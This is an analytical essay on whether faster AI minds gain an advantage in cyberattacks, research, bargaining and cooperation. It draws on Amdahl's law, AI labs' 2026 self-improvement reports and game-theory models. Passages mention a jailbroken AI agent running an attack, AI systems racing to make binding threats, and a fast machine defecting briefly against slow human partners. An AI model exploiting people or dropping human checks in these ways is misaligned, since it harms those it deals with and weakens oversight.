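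Attackers relied less on people during 2026. In November, Google reported that criminals were using a system that could turn newly released patches into attacks without human involvement. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying that such systems "currently trade stealth for velocity". The researchers also counted 11 attacks a month on flaws that had no patch, up from at least eight in 2025.

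Yet some AI-run attacks have been slow. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions* describes a campaign in which the successful attacks took about 23 hours each, at a cost of roughly $50. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* covers an operation that ran for more than two weeks against a European telecommunications company, with its operator checking in occasionally. AI gave these attackers throughput, since one person could attack over a thousand targets without attending to any of them for long.

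Defenders have also gained speed, but some of that speed creates more work. AI finds flaws faster than people can sort through the reports, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links the resulting backlog to the closure of programmes that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. After one set of patches in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack demonstrations appeared, probably written by AI. They did not work, but defenders still had to check them.

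### Whether speed favours attack or defence

In August 2026, a criminal campaign began four days after two flaws in printer-management software were disclosed, and it hit hundreds of organisations. A company that took 43 days to install the patch would have been more than five weeks late. Suppose another company needed two days to analyse the problem and seven more to test the patch, approve it and wait for a quiet night to install it. If AI cut the analysis to a few minutes, the company would still finish three days after the attacks began.

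A defender could skip testing its patches, but rushing is riskier for defenders than for attackers. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and disrupting hospitals. An attacker whose program fails on nine networks can try a tenth, but a hospital whose patch disables one computer in ten has an emergency. If the hospital leaves one in ten unpatched, an intruder may need only one of those computers to get in.

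Organisations can shorten the delay by deciding in advance which patches to install first. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the American government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix a flaw within three days if it meets four conditions, including that attackers already use it and can automate the attack. At one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws were that urgent, while 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

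Defenders can do better once an intruder is inside, because they own the network and can set it to disconnect a suspicious computer within seconds. That is fast enough to respond to an attack that spreads in 29 minutes, while an analyst who takes an hour to study an alert would be too late. A false alarm interrupts one employee's work for an hour, which is much less disruptive than a failed patch on every machine. But disconnecting a computer that controls a factory might do more damage than the intruder would.

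Software makers also see their programs before attackers do, so they can use AI to find and repair flaws before release and avoid a race to patch them. This helps little with the enormous amount of older software already in use. For now, speed favours the attacker when safety depends on thousands of organisations installing a patch, but it can favour the defender when a prepared response runs automatically and mistakes do little harm.

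### What makes a contest a pure race

Latency arbitrage is close to a pure race, in which the first firm takes the whole profit. Every step, from seeing the price to owning the shares, is a message between computers, and the trade takes effect before anyone reviews it.

Speed is worth much less where any of these is missing. A spy who enters a network in 27 seconds instead of an hour gains little if the valuable documents arrive months later. A criminal can lock a company's files in minutes but must wait while its directors decide whether to pay. If a bank holds every large transfer until the next morning so that an employee can call the customer, a thief who sends the order in a millisecond waits as long as one who fills in the form by hand.

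## What faster thinking cannot shorten

Few contests depend on speed alone. The common objection to large claims about fast minds is that the world does not speed up with them. A biologist who thought a thousand times faster than a colleague would still wait about a day for human cells to divide, and a builder who thought that fast would still wait for the crane.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers with many processors, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share p of the time a task needs, and a mind does that thinking k times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

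1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for deliveries and test results, so the share spent thinking, p, is 0.8. If thinking is 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000), it takes about two hours, but the waiting still takes 20 days, so the whole project is only about five times faster. Even an infinitely fast mind would need those 20 days, so faster thinking can never speed up this project more than fivefold.

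| Share of time spent thinking | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | No limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Once k is large, reducing the waiting saves far more time than thinking even faster. If someone cut the 20 days of waiting to five, the mind at k = 1,000 would finish in about five days, which no increase in k could achieve.

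The same waits seem much longer to the fast mind. At k = 1,000,000, a network round trip of 100 milliseconds takes about 28 subjective hours. Like someone playing chess by post, the mind could prepare a reply to every likely answer or work on something else in the meantime, but it couldn't make the answer come sooner.

### Kinds of delay

A container ship takes about a month to sail from China to northern Europe, whoever plans the voyage. Moving a machine a hundred times as fast takes 10,000 times the energy, even before air resistance, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Existing drones and cranes would break long before reaching that speed. A faster mind can still get more work out of them by keeping them busy. If a factory robot spends a third of its day waiting for instructions, eliminating the wait would raise its output by half.

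Faster thinking does not speed up growth or chemical reactions. Builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its rated strength, and wheat takes months to ripen. Heat or a catalyst speeds up some reactions, but too much heat weakens concrete and kills cells.

Experiments add more delay when each depends on the result of the one before. Tests on animals can take months, and tests on people can take years. Directly observing whether a drug protects people for ten years takes ten years.

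A researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for computing runs to finish, and training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. If the researcher is itself a program, it may also need the same chips as its experiments.

The other major delay is waiting for people to read, meet, vote or sign. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of American regulators, who met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One reason may have been that the law requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

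### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and the other is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add little. Borrowing an idea from economics, he argues that a world with abundant intelligence would run short of something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot.

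He lists five things it might run short of. The first is the speed of the outside world, which covers most of the delays above. The second is data, which is much scarcer than theories in particle physics. The third is complexity, since some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days.

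The fourth item is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The last is physical law, including the speed of light and the minimum energy that computing requires. This is the firmest limit but perhaps the least pressing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that the fundamental limits may lie well beyond the practical ones.

Amodei imagines a population of AI geniuses like the one in *The Adolescence of Technology*, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year.

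Making 1,000 years of progress in ten years is the same average rate as making 100 years of progress in one, but it leaves more time for the first results to arrive. Amodei thinks that experiments and equipment have an unavoidable delay and need a certain number of rounds, but that a great many projects could go through those rounds at once. Total progress might then be modest after one year and enormous after ten. For two rivals a year apart, the first year may matter more.

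Speed alone would not produce even the tenfold gain. If waiting makes up half the time in biological research, a mind at k = 100 only doubles the pace. A tenfold gain at that speed would require waiting to make up no more than about 9 per cent of the time. Amodei's forecast therefore depends largely on the number of copies and on how well they choose their work.

His evidence that better choices would help comes from the history of biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that the same few people often make several of these discoveries. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

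Some of those 25 years probably passed because biologists missed a connection that more thought could have revealed sooner. But the delay was less avoidable than it looks in hindsight. In the 1980s CRISPR was one unexplained pattern among many, and biologists recognised its purpose only when they had enough virus genomes to compare it with.

Amodei expects the constraints to loosen over time, since intelligent systems might invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments or help build a larger particle accelerator. Some of his readers think he underestimates how much they will loosen, and ask how anyone could be confident that a given delay is unavoidable. Nobody can, but finding a way to avoid a delay also takes time, and a larger accelerator that opens in ten years can't affect a contest that ends in two.

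### Slow tools and a remark by Jeff Dean

Delays can arise even when the whole task takes place inside a computer. According to Jones (2026), in *Your AI Is 50x Faster. You're Getting 2x*, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that an infinitely fast model would improve productivity only two- to threefold because the tools it uses are slow.

The remark goes back to a conversation between Dean and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports Dean's reasoning but not the figure. His example was a compiler, which turns code into a form the computer can run. Programmers hardly notice how long it takes to start, but for an agent that works much faster than they do, the same delay can take up much of the time spent on a job. He concluded that toolmakers need to redesign their tools, and that business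 software should follow.

Jones's version turns this point about delay into one about productivity, and it omits the condition that the ceiling holds only if the tools stay as they are. Suppose an agent takes an hour to do a task, spending 40 minutes thinking and 20 waiting for tools. An infinitely fast model would finish in 20 minutes, three times as fast. If the tools then became ten times faster, it would finish in two minutes, 30 times as fast as it originally did. Productivity can also rise without any task getting faster, because one person can set ten agents to work at once.

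The maximum speedup also depends on the task. When Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol at two speeds, the results implied that infinitely fast writing would make the professional tasks eight or nine times faster and the exam questions about 13 times faster. For an agent that spends most of its time compiling large programs, the maximum could easily be less than threefold.

### Ways round the delays

People who expect more from speed have several replies, each of which works against some delays and not others.

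A fast mind could need fewer experiments because it would choose them better. At k = 100, a week-long experiment gives it almost two years to plan the next one. If that planning cut a chain of 30 such experiments to 12, the work would take 12 weeks instead of 30. Amdahl's formula misses this saving because it treats the waiting as fixed. But at least one experiment is still needed to decide between theories that agree on everything already observed, as in the dispute over the falling apple.

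Some evidence suggests that machines are getting better at these choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Better models probably explain most of the rise, so the result reflects quality of thought more than speed.

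Simulation can replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up less. Chip design is a strong example of what simulation can do. Each time Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to adapt a library of up to 3,000 standard circuit parts. Dally said this used to take eight people about ten months. A program that learns by trial and error now produces better layouts than the human designers did.

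Engineers understand circuits well enough for a computer to score each layout. Nobody understands the human body nearly as well, and learning how it works takes the very experiments that a simulation is meant to replace.

Parallel work helps when the projects are independent. If each of 100 drugs has a 5 per cent chance of working, testing them all at once gives a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one does. If each trial lasts a year, the results still take a year, and somebody has to pay for all 100. Extra laboratories hardly help when each test depends on the result of the one before.

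Other delays exist only because people are slow or have set up procedures for their own convenience. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so if a weak drug needs 1,000 patients, one five times as strong might need 40. Recruiting 40 patients is much quicker, but doctors still have to wait for the effect to appear.

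A fast mind can't always remove a delay caused by a rule, because other people control the rule. Some of these rules also exist to catch mistakes, like the testing requirements that make hospitals slow to patch their computers. But competitors who let machines act without waiting for a person will gain time on those who don't, which creates pressure to drop the checks.

A mind without a body can use software to order materials, run laboratory equipment and send instructions to hired workers, so it needn't build robots first. A hundred surveyors could measure a hundred sites in a day, and none would have to wait for a decision. But each would still walk at a person's pace, and might ask questions, refuse or tell someone else about the job.

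### AI research as a test

AI research is well suited to benefit from faster thinking, since most of it happens inside computers and the companies that do it can use their own best models. These companies' reports from late 2026 seem to contradict one another.

Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that the code contributed per engineer in July to September was more than 45 times the daily average for 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI research from start to finish. In an interview on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits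 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The first figure measures the output of one stage of the work. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. Engineers also run many agents at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were running at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. Much of the 45-fold increase is therefore throughput, and some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

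Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its work get smaller as they cover more of the process. Earlier in 2026, when the increase in code was eightfold, 130 employees estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, according to Tokenfeed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic judged its research as a whole to be significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

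Amdahl's formula gives the overall speedup when only part of a task gets faster. If writing code took 40 per cent of the time in a research project and became 45 times faster, the project would go only 1.6 times faster. The other 60 per cent, spent choosing questions, waiting for training runs, working out why they failed and checking the code, would take as long as before.

DeepMind's report describes much the same division of labour. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code, but people still had to edit about 88 per cent of changes and remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing failed training. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The lab surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. After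 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091 before.

That is 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the figures are consistent with either a modest speed-up or none. Gemini 4 Argon, the model the report covers, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more investment and computing power.

Kavukcuoglu's remark is about what caused the gains, not whether they came faster than before. If each advance takes more work than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, so AI could be a major factor even if progress isn't accelerating. He also credited AI with the faster release schedule. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but quicker engineering could bring out several versions close together even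 if the underlying research moved no faster. The interview came six weeks after the report, which is long enough for some change but too short to show a new trend.

So all three statements can be true: Anthropic's engineers produce far more code, DeepMind could not detect faster progress overall, and AI still contributed a good deal to DeepMind's progress.

Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies reviewing as the next bottleneck after writing, and Anthropic already met this problem when Claude began to produce more code than its staff could check. Forward Future quotes Anthropic as suggesting that if AI takes over reviewing too, chip manufacturing or the expansion of the electricity grid, rather than intelligence, could limit progress.

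*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models that case. It compares the computing power that data centres could supply when AI reaches a general human level with the amount such AI would need. If they can supply eight times what is needed, construction keeps ahead of the software's needs all the way to superintelligence. If they can supply only twice as much, the software's needs outgrow the supply partway, and further progress must wait for new power supplies, cooling and buildings.

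## Bargaining and commitment between fast and slow parties

A fast mind has to wait for goods to ship and concrete to harden whether or not anyone opposes it. When it has an opponent, its best move also depends on what the other side does and which side learns the other's move first. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, shows that speed helps in some contests and hurts in others.

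### Acting last and acting first

In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails without showing it. The first player takes both coins if they match, and the second player takes both if they differ. Someone who chooses at random wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. But if the second player can see the first player's coin in time to turn their own, the second player wins every time, as the robot hand in Tokyo does at rock-paper-scissors. A slower player has to hide their move until the opponent can no longer respond, as bidders do with sealed bids.

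In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point to the other, nobody gains or loses if both swerve, and both lose 100 points if they crash. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees this in time to swerve, because the other driver would rather lose 1 point than 100.

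Quick reactions can hurt a player in the game of chicken. Suppose a person has to start turning while the cars are still 60 metres apart, but an automatic driver can wait until the gap is 20 metres. If the person hasn't turned by 60 metres, only the automatic driver can prevent a crash, and a sensible one will swerve. A person who knows this can keep going. To win, the automatic driver has to disable its own steering early enough for the person to notice, understand and start turning by the 60-metre point.

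Firms can also gain by moving first, as the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price in dollars is 12 minus their combined output in thousands of units. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4,000 units and earns $16,000. In Stackelberg competition, one firm commits to its output first, and the other sees it before choosing its own. The leader makes 6,000 units, the follower's best response is to make 3,000, and they earn $18,000 and $9,000. If the follower doesn't see the leader's choice and makes 4,000, the leader earns only $12,000. So the leader gains only if the follower sees its choice, and the follower would earn more if neither firm could see the other's.

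*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Schelling (1956), applied this reasoning to negotiation. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if the price is more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 including the forfeit, so the seller can believe that the buyer will refuse it. The tactic fails if the seller has already made a similar commitment not to sell for less than $19,000, or if the seller can pay the third person to cancel the bet.

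Schelling then supposed that the two sides bargain by letter, and that an offer binds its author once signed. If their letters cross in the post, they have committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. A party who can't receive messages may have the advantage, if the other side knows it, because no letter can deter that party from committing.

A slow party can resemble one that can't be reached. Suppose a company's board takes a week to read and discuss any message, and a machine on the other side reads replies at once. The machine can commit first, but its commitment can't influence the board for a week, and the board may adopt a binding position of its own in that time. A cautious machine would hold back from committing to avoid a deadlock. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) finds a related advantage in a model of bargaining before a deadline. A bargainer who has lost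 track of the date may reasonably refuse a final offer, hoping for a better one, and the other side then concedes to keep the talks from failing.

### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) fears that advanced AI systems might bind themselves too early. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in, and usually gives in to credible threats itself, so it gains by committing before others do. But the earlier it commits, the less it knows about the world and the agents it will face. All the agents would do better if they all waited and learned more, but each has a reason to commit first.

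In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but with slightly different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of energy, and system A can use all of it but system B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to 67 and B to 50, their demands add up to 117 units. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

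Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which each agent learns of the others' commitments and makes its own, not to clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. Suppose a machine at k = 10,000 works out in an afternoon that a slow rival will refuse anything less than 70 per cent of some disputed resource. If the machine hasn't yet committed itself, it now has a reason to settle for 30 per cent, just as it would if the rival had announced its position, even if that announcement is a year away.

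One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo replies that they may commit before they are wise enough to see it, since they are trying to avoid waiting. Another objection is that people seldom make or carry out devastating threats. He answers that people can hardly ever bind themselves completely, whereas an AI might do so by changing its own code. He calls his claims strong but weakly held, and isn't certain the problem is big.

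Economists have long doubted that bargainers can bind themselves. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) follows Schelling in doubting it, since an opponent can ignore a "final" offer unless carrying out the threat would be in the interest of the party who made it. An AI could solve part of this problem by changing its own code, but the other side would still have to check that the code it has seen is the code that is running, and that nobody can change it back. A fast opponent might do that in a minute, but a person might need months, and the commitment would have little effect on them until they had finished checking.

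Binding commitments can also make deadlock more likely. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which bargainers make demands without knowing how large a penalty they will face for backing down. Talks in the model sometimes fail, and a larger penalty doesn't necessarily make failure rarer.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first proposed that an AI could avoid giving way to others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now suggests only that the scheme might prevent disaster when the parties' demands overlap slightly.

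Yudkowsky has popularised a different answer, refusing unfair offers some of the time. In the energy example, B thinks A deserves 50 units, but A demands 67. If B accepts with a probability just below three-quarters, A's average gain is just below 50, so A would have done no worse by asking for 50. Even if neither side changes its idea of fairness, almost three deals in four still go ahead. But A has to know B's rule before making its demand, so B has to announce the rule early, which is itself a commitment.

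### Who can afford to wait

Speed also affects bargaining when nobody can make a binding commitment. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties divide a surplus, such as the profit from a joint project. The first party proposes a division and the second accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, some time passes before it makes its own proposal, and they alternate until one accepts. Delay makes any agreement worth less to both.

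Suppose that waiting one round multiplies the value of an agreement by d<sub>1</sub> for the first party and d<sub>2</sub> for the second. Let x be the first party's share when it makes the proposal, and y the second party's share when it does. A proposer offers just enough to make the other side accept instead of waiting, so 1 − x = d<sub>2</sub>y and 1 − y = d<sub>1</sub>x. Solving these equations gives

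x = (1 − d<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − d<sub>1</sub>d<sub>2</sub>)

If waiting a round costs the first party 1 per cent and the second 2 per cent, the first gets 67 per cent. The parties agree at once, because both can work out what would happen if they didn't. As the time between offers shrinks to nothing, it no longer matters who goes first, and the first party's share approaches

r<sub>2</sub> / (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>)

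Here r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> measure the first and second parties' impatience, the rate at which delay reduces the value of an agreement to each. Binmore and colleagues write that a party always does better by being more patient.

The formula can be applied to minds of different speeds, although neither Rubinstein's result nor their account of it concerns such minds. Suppose a machine at k = 100 discounts the future by subjective time as heavily as a person does. A week's wait then feels like almost two years to it, and r<sub>1</sub> is 100 times r<sub>2</sub>. Its share is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. In general its share would be 1/(1 + k), so a faster mind would get a smaller share.

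This deduction depends on several assumptions that may well be false. The table shows how the result changes if the person's impatience is 5 per cent a year and, when talks fail, the person gets nothing and the machine also gets nothing unless it has an alternative.

| Situation of the machine at k = 100 | Its share |
|---|---|
| It discounts by subjective time | 1% |
| It does so, but the talks have a 1.4% chance of collapsing each day | 34% |
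| It does so, but has found an alternative worth 40% of the surplus | 40% |
| It does so, but makes 100 offers for each one the person makes | 50% |
| It discounts by the calendar | 50% |
| It discounts by subjective time, but pauses itself while it waits | almost 100% |

The machine may have no reason to discount by subjective time, because losses from interest payments, spoiling goods and competitors depend on calendar time, however long the wait feels. Binmore and colleagues show that bargaining power becomes more equal when the main danger is that an outside event will end the talks, because both sides face the same risk.

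A program might also stop running until the reply arrives. No subjective time would pass for it, so the wait would be no burden and it would become the more patient side. While paused, however, it couldn't watch for new dangers or do other work.

If the machine stays awake while it waits, it can look for another partner. According to Binmore and colleagues, an alternative makes no difference if it is worth less than the bargainer would get anyway. If it is worth more, the bargainer gets the value of the alternative and the other side keeps the rest. A machine expecting a 1 per cent share would therefore gain from even a poor alternative.

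*Walrasian Bargaining* notes that the division in Rubinstein's model depends on how often each side makes offers as well as on the two discount rates. The 50 per cent in the table comes from a version in which chance decides who makes each offer and the machine is 100 times as likely to be chosen as the person. But the additional offers give the machine more power only if the person has time to consider them.

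The formula becomes unreliable when offers follow each other very quickly and the parties can't divide the surplus finely enough. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (1990) shows that any division can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. People also care about more than delay. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* finds that rationality, learning and fairness all influenced the outcome, and that players tended to refuse unequal offers.

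In other models, the bargainers choose when to speak. *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* (Perry and Reny) shows that if both sides can react almost instantly, they reach an efficient agreement much like Rubinstein's. In *Costly Decisions and Sequential Bargaining* (Costain, 2017), a bargainer who decides faster makes more mistakes, so agreement takes time and the parties sometimes reject offers. A machine at k = 100 would suffer less from this tradeoff, since it could do the equivalent of an hour's thinking in 36 seconds.

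The time a bargainer takes to answer can also reveal information, because people answer quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Konovalov and Krajbich, in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers took longer to reject an offer when they were giving up more by refusing it. A seller who notices a long pause before a refusal can infer that the buyer was tempted. A fast machine could hide its own hesitation by always answering after exactly ten seconds, and it could still time the person's answers.

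### Cooperation through quick retaliation

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 10 points. If only one defects, the defector earns x, which is more than 10, and the other earns nothing. If both defect, each earns y, which is less than 10. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators.

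*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) tested whether people cooperate more when they can respond faster. Students played a prisoner's dilemma in 60-second rounds, each with a new anonymous partner, and earned 5 cents a point. In the continuous version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and their partner saw the change in less than 50 milliseconds. Another version divided the minute into eight steps, and players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In the one-shot version, they learned it at the end of the minute. The table gives the median share of the time that both players cooperated, after some practice.

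| Payoffs | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 14, y = 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| x = 18, y = 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| x = 14, y = 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| x = 18, y = 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In the continuous game, players typically answered a defection in 0.62 seconds. With x = 18 and y = 4, a defector gains 8 points a minute until the partner responds, for a total of about 0.08 points, or less than half a cent. If both then defect for half a minute, each loses 3 points. In the one-shot version, a defector gains the full 8 points and the partner can't retaliate. Quick responses also limit the loss from offering cooperation, since a player whose partner doesn't follow can soon switch back. Of the pairs that began with at least one player defecting, 95 per cent reached mutual cooperation at some point, typically within three seconds. Defection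 usually returned only in the last three seconds, when little time was left to punish it.

Friedman and Oprea then ran sessions with between two and 60 steps a minute, using x = 18 and y = 4. With two or four steps, cooperation never got started. With 60, it came close to the rate in continuous play. Their model predicts a median rate of

1 − √2 × xτ / (10 − y)

where τ is the delay before a player can respond, as a fraction of the whole game. For these payoffs, the prediction is 96 per cent when τ is a hundredth, 47 per cent when it is an eighth and zero when it is a quarter. The results were close to this, although Friedman and Oprea say that other strategies could also be equilibria of the same game.

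*Continuous Cooperation*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, draws from the experiment the practical lesson that it is often easier to make people interact more frequently than to make them live longer or care more about the future. But cooperation between fast parties can harm everyone else. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system from the early 1990s that let US airlines change their fares quickly and watch each other's. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped the airlines keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

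The model assumes that both players have the same reaction time. If only one is fast, the same reasoning suggests that the slow player has little to gain from defecting, because the fast player punishes it at once, but that the fast player can defect briefly and return to cooperation before the slow one responds. Some students tried this tactic, which Friedman and Oprea call "blitzing". In one game a player switched back and forth several times, gaining a fraction of a cent each time, until the partner defected too.

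A much faster player could do this continuously. With x = 18 and y = 4, a machine that defects half the time against a person who always cooperates averages 14 points, and the person averages 5. If the person's only alternative is permanent mutual defection, which yields 4 points, the person may do better to keep cooperating.

The person can do better by judging the machine on its record, without trying to catch each defection. Suppose the person checks the score every ten seconds and, if the machine has defected, responds by defecting for the next twenty seconds. The machine can gain at most 1.3 points in ten seconds and then loses 2 points during the punishment. This would discourage defection until about the last half minute, provided the person has a reliable record and the machine knows the rule.

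### What a slow party can do in advance

A slow party can prepare an automatic response, a rule that acts without waiting for a decision. For example, a supplier's system might stop deliveries as soon as a customer misses a payment. If the customer knows about the rule, it can deter missed payments as well as punish them. But a rule that acts at once leaves no time to correct a mistake. If it checks a sensor every second, and the sensor gives a false alarm once in a million checks, the rule will be triggered by mistake about 30 times a year. A prepared response also covers only the situations that somebody foresaw.

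A tripwire ensures that an attack will bring in a stronger response, even if that response takes time. During the Cold War, the small American, British and French garrisons in West Berlin could not have held the city. But an attack would have killed their soldiers, and their governments would have found it hard to stay out of the war that followed. The defenders didn't need to react quickly, as long as the attacker believed that they would react eventually. An opponent may still advance in steps that are each too small to trigger a response, and an accident may trigger one that nobody wanted. The danger of an accidental response is greatest when nuclear forces are on alert.

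A slow party can delegate to a fast agent that can respond to unexpected moves. Schelling points out that an agent can also strengthen a bargaining position if its instructions are hard to change and the other side knows it. A person might authorise a program to pay up to $16,000 for a house and arrange to be unreachable until the sale is over. The seller then can't get more, but if a better house comes up at $16,500, the program can't buy it. Wider authority would avoid that problem, but the program could then misjudge an offer or be tricked, and its owner would find out only afterwards. If both sides use fast agents, the agents may also set off a chain of reactions that neither owner has time to stop.

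Agreed minimum delays slow both sides down, as speed bumps do on some stock exchanges. A country that wants to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, must give three months' notice. Such a delay helps only if it gives the slow side time to understand the move and respond, and if the slow side would notice cheating. The fast side still has more time to plan its next move, since three months is about 25 years of subjective time for a mind at k = 100.

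Delays can also weaken cooperation, because they postpone retaliation. When students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment had to wait up to an eighth of the game to respond, mutual cooperation fell from 89 to 25 per cent. An agreement could avoid some of this by delaying new demands and attacks but not responses to them. It would need to define responses clearly, since a side could otherwise attack without waiting and claim to be retaliating.

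## Warning time before a hazard or a stronger intelligence arrives

On the morning of 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had detected it because it approached from the direction of the Sun. The flash drew people to their windows, and just under a minute and a half later the blast wave blew in the glass. *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization* (Harris, Boslough and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 1,500 people needed treatment. Yulia Karbysheva, a schoolteacher who didn't know what the flash was, told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. The glass cut her badly but missed all of them.

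People can get under a desk in ninety seconds, but moving an asteroid would take years. The value of a warning also depends on what is coming. An asteroid doesn't react to people's preparations, but an enemy can choose weapons that arrive sooner, and can mistake defensive preparations for the start of an attack. A more intelligent opponent could use the same time to plan, and might get more done in it than people would.

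### Moving an asteroid

To make an asteroid miss the Earth, engineers would usually try to change when it arrives. The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that crosses the Earth's path several minutes early or late will miss.

Pushing an asteroid forwards makes it arrive later, as Payez and Schoenmaekers (2017) explain in *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design*. The extra speed carries it onto a wider orbit, which takes longer to complete. Slowing it down makes it arrive earlier. The change in arrival time grows with every orbit, so a push achieves more the earlier it is made.

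For a circular orbit the effect is easy to calculate. If the asteroid moves at speed v and the push changes this by a small amount u, the time it takes to go round the Sun changes by a fraction 3u/v. After a time t it is therefore off schedule by 3ut/v. At speed v, that corresponds to a distance of

s = 3ut

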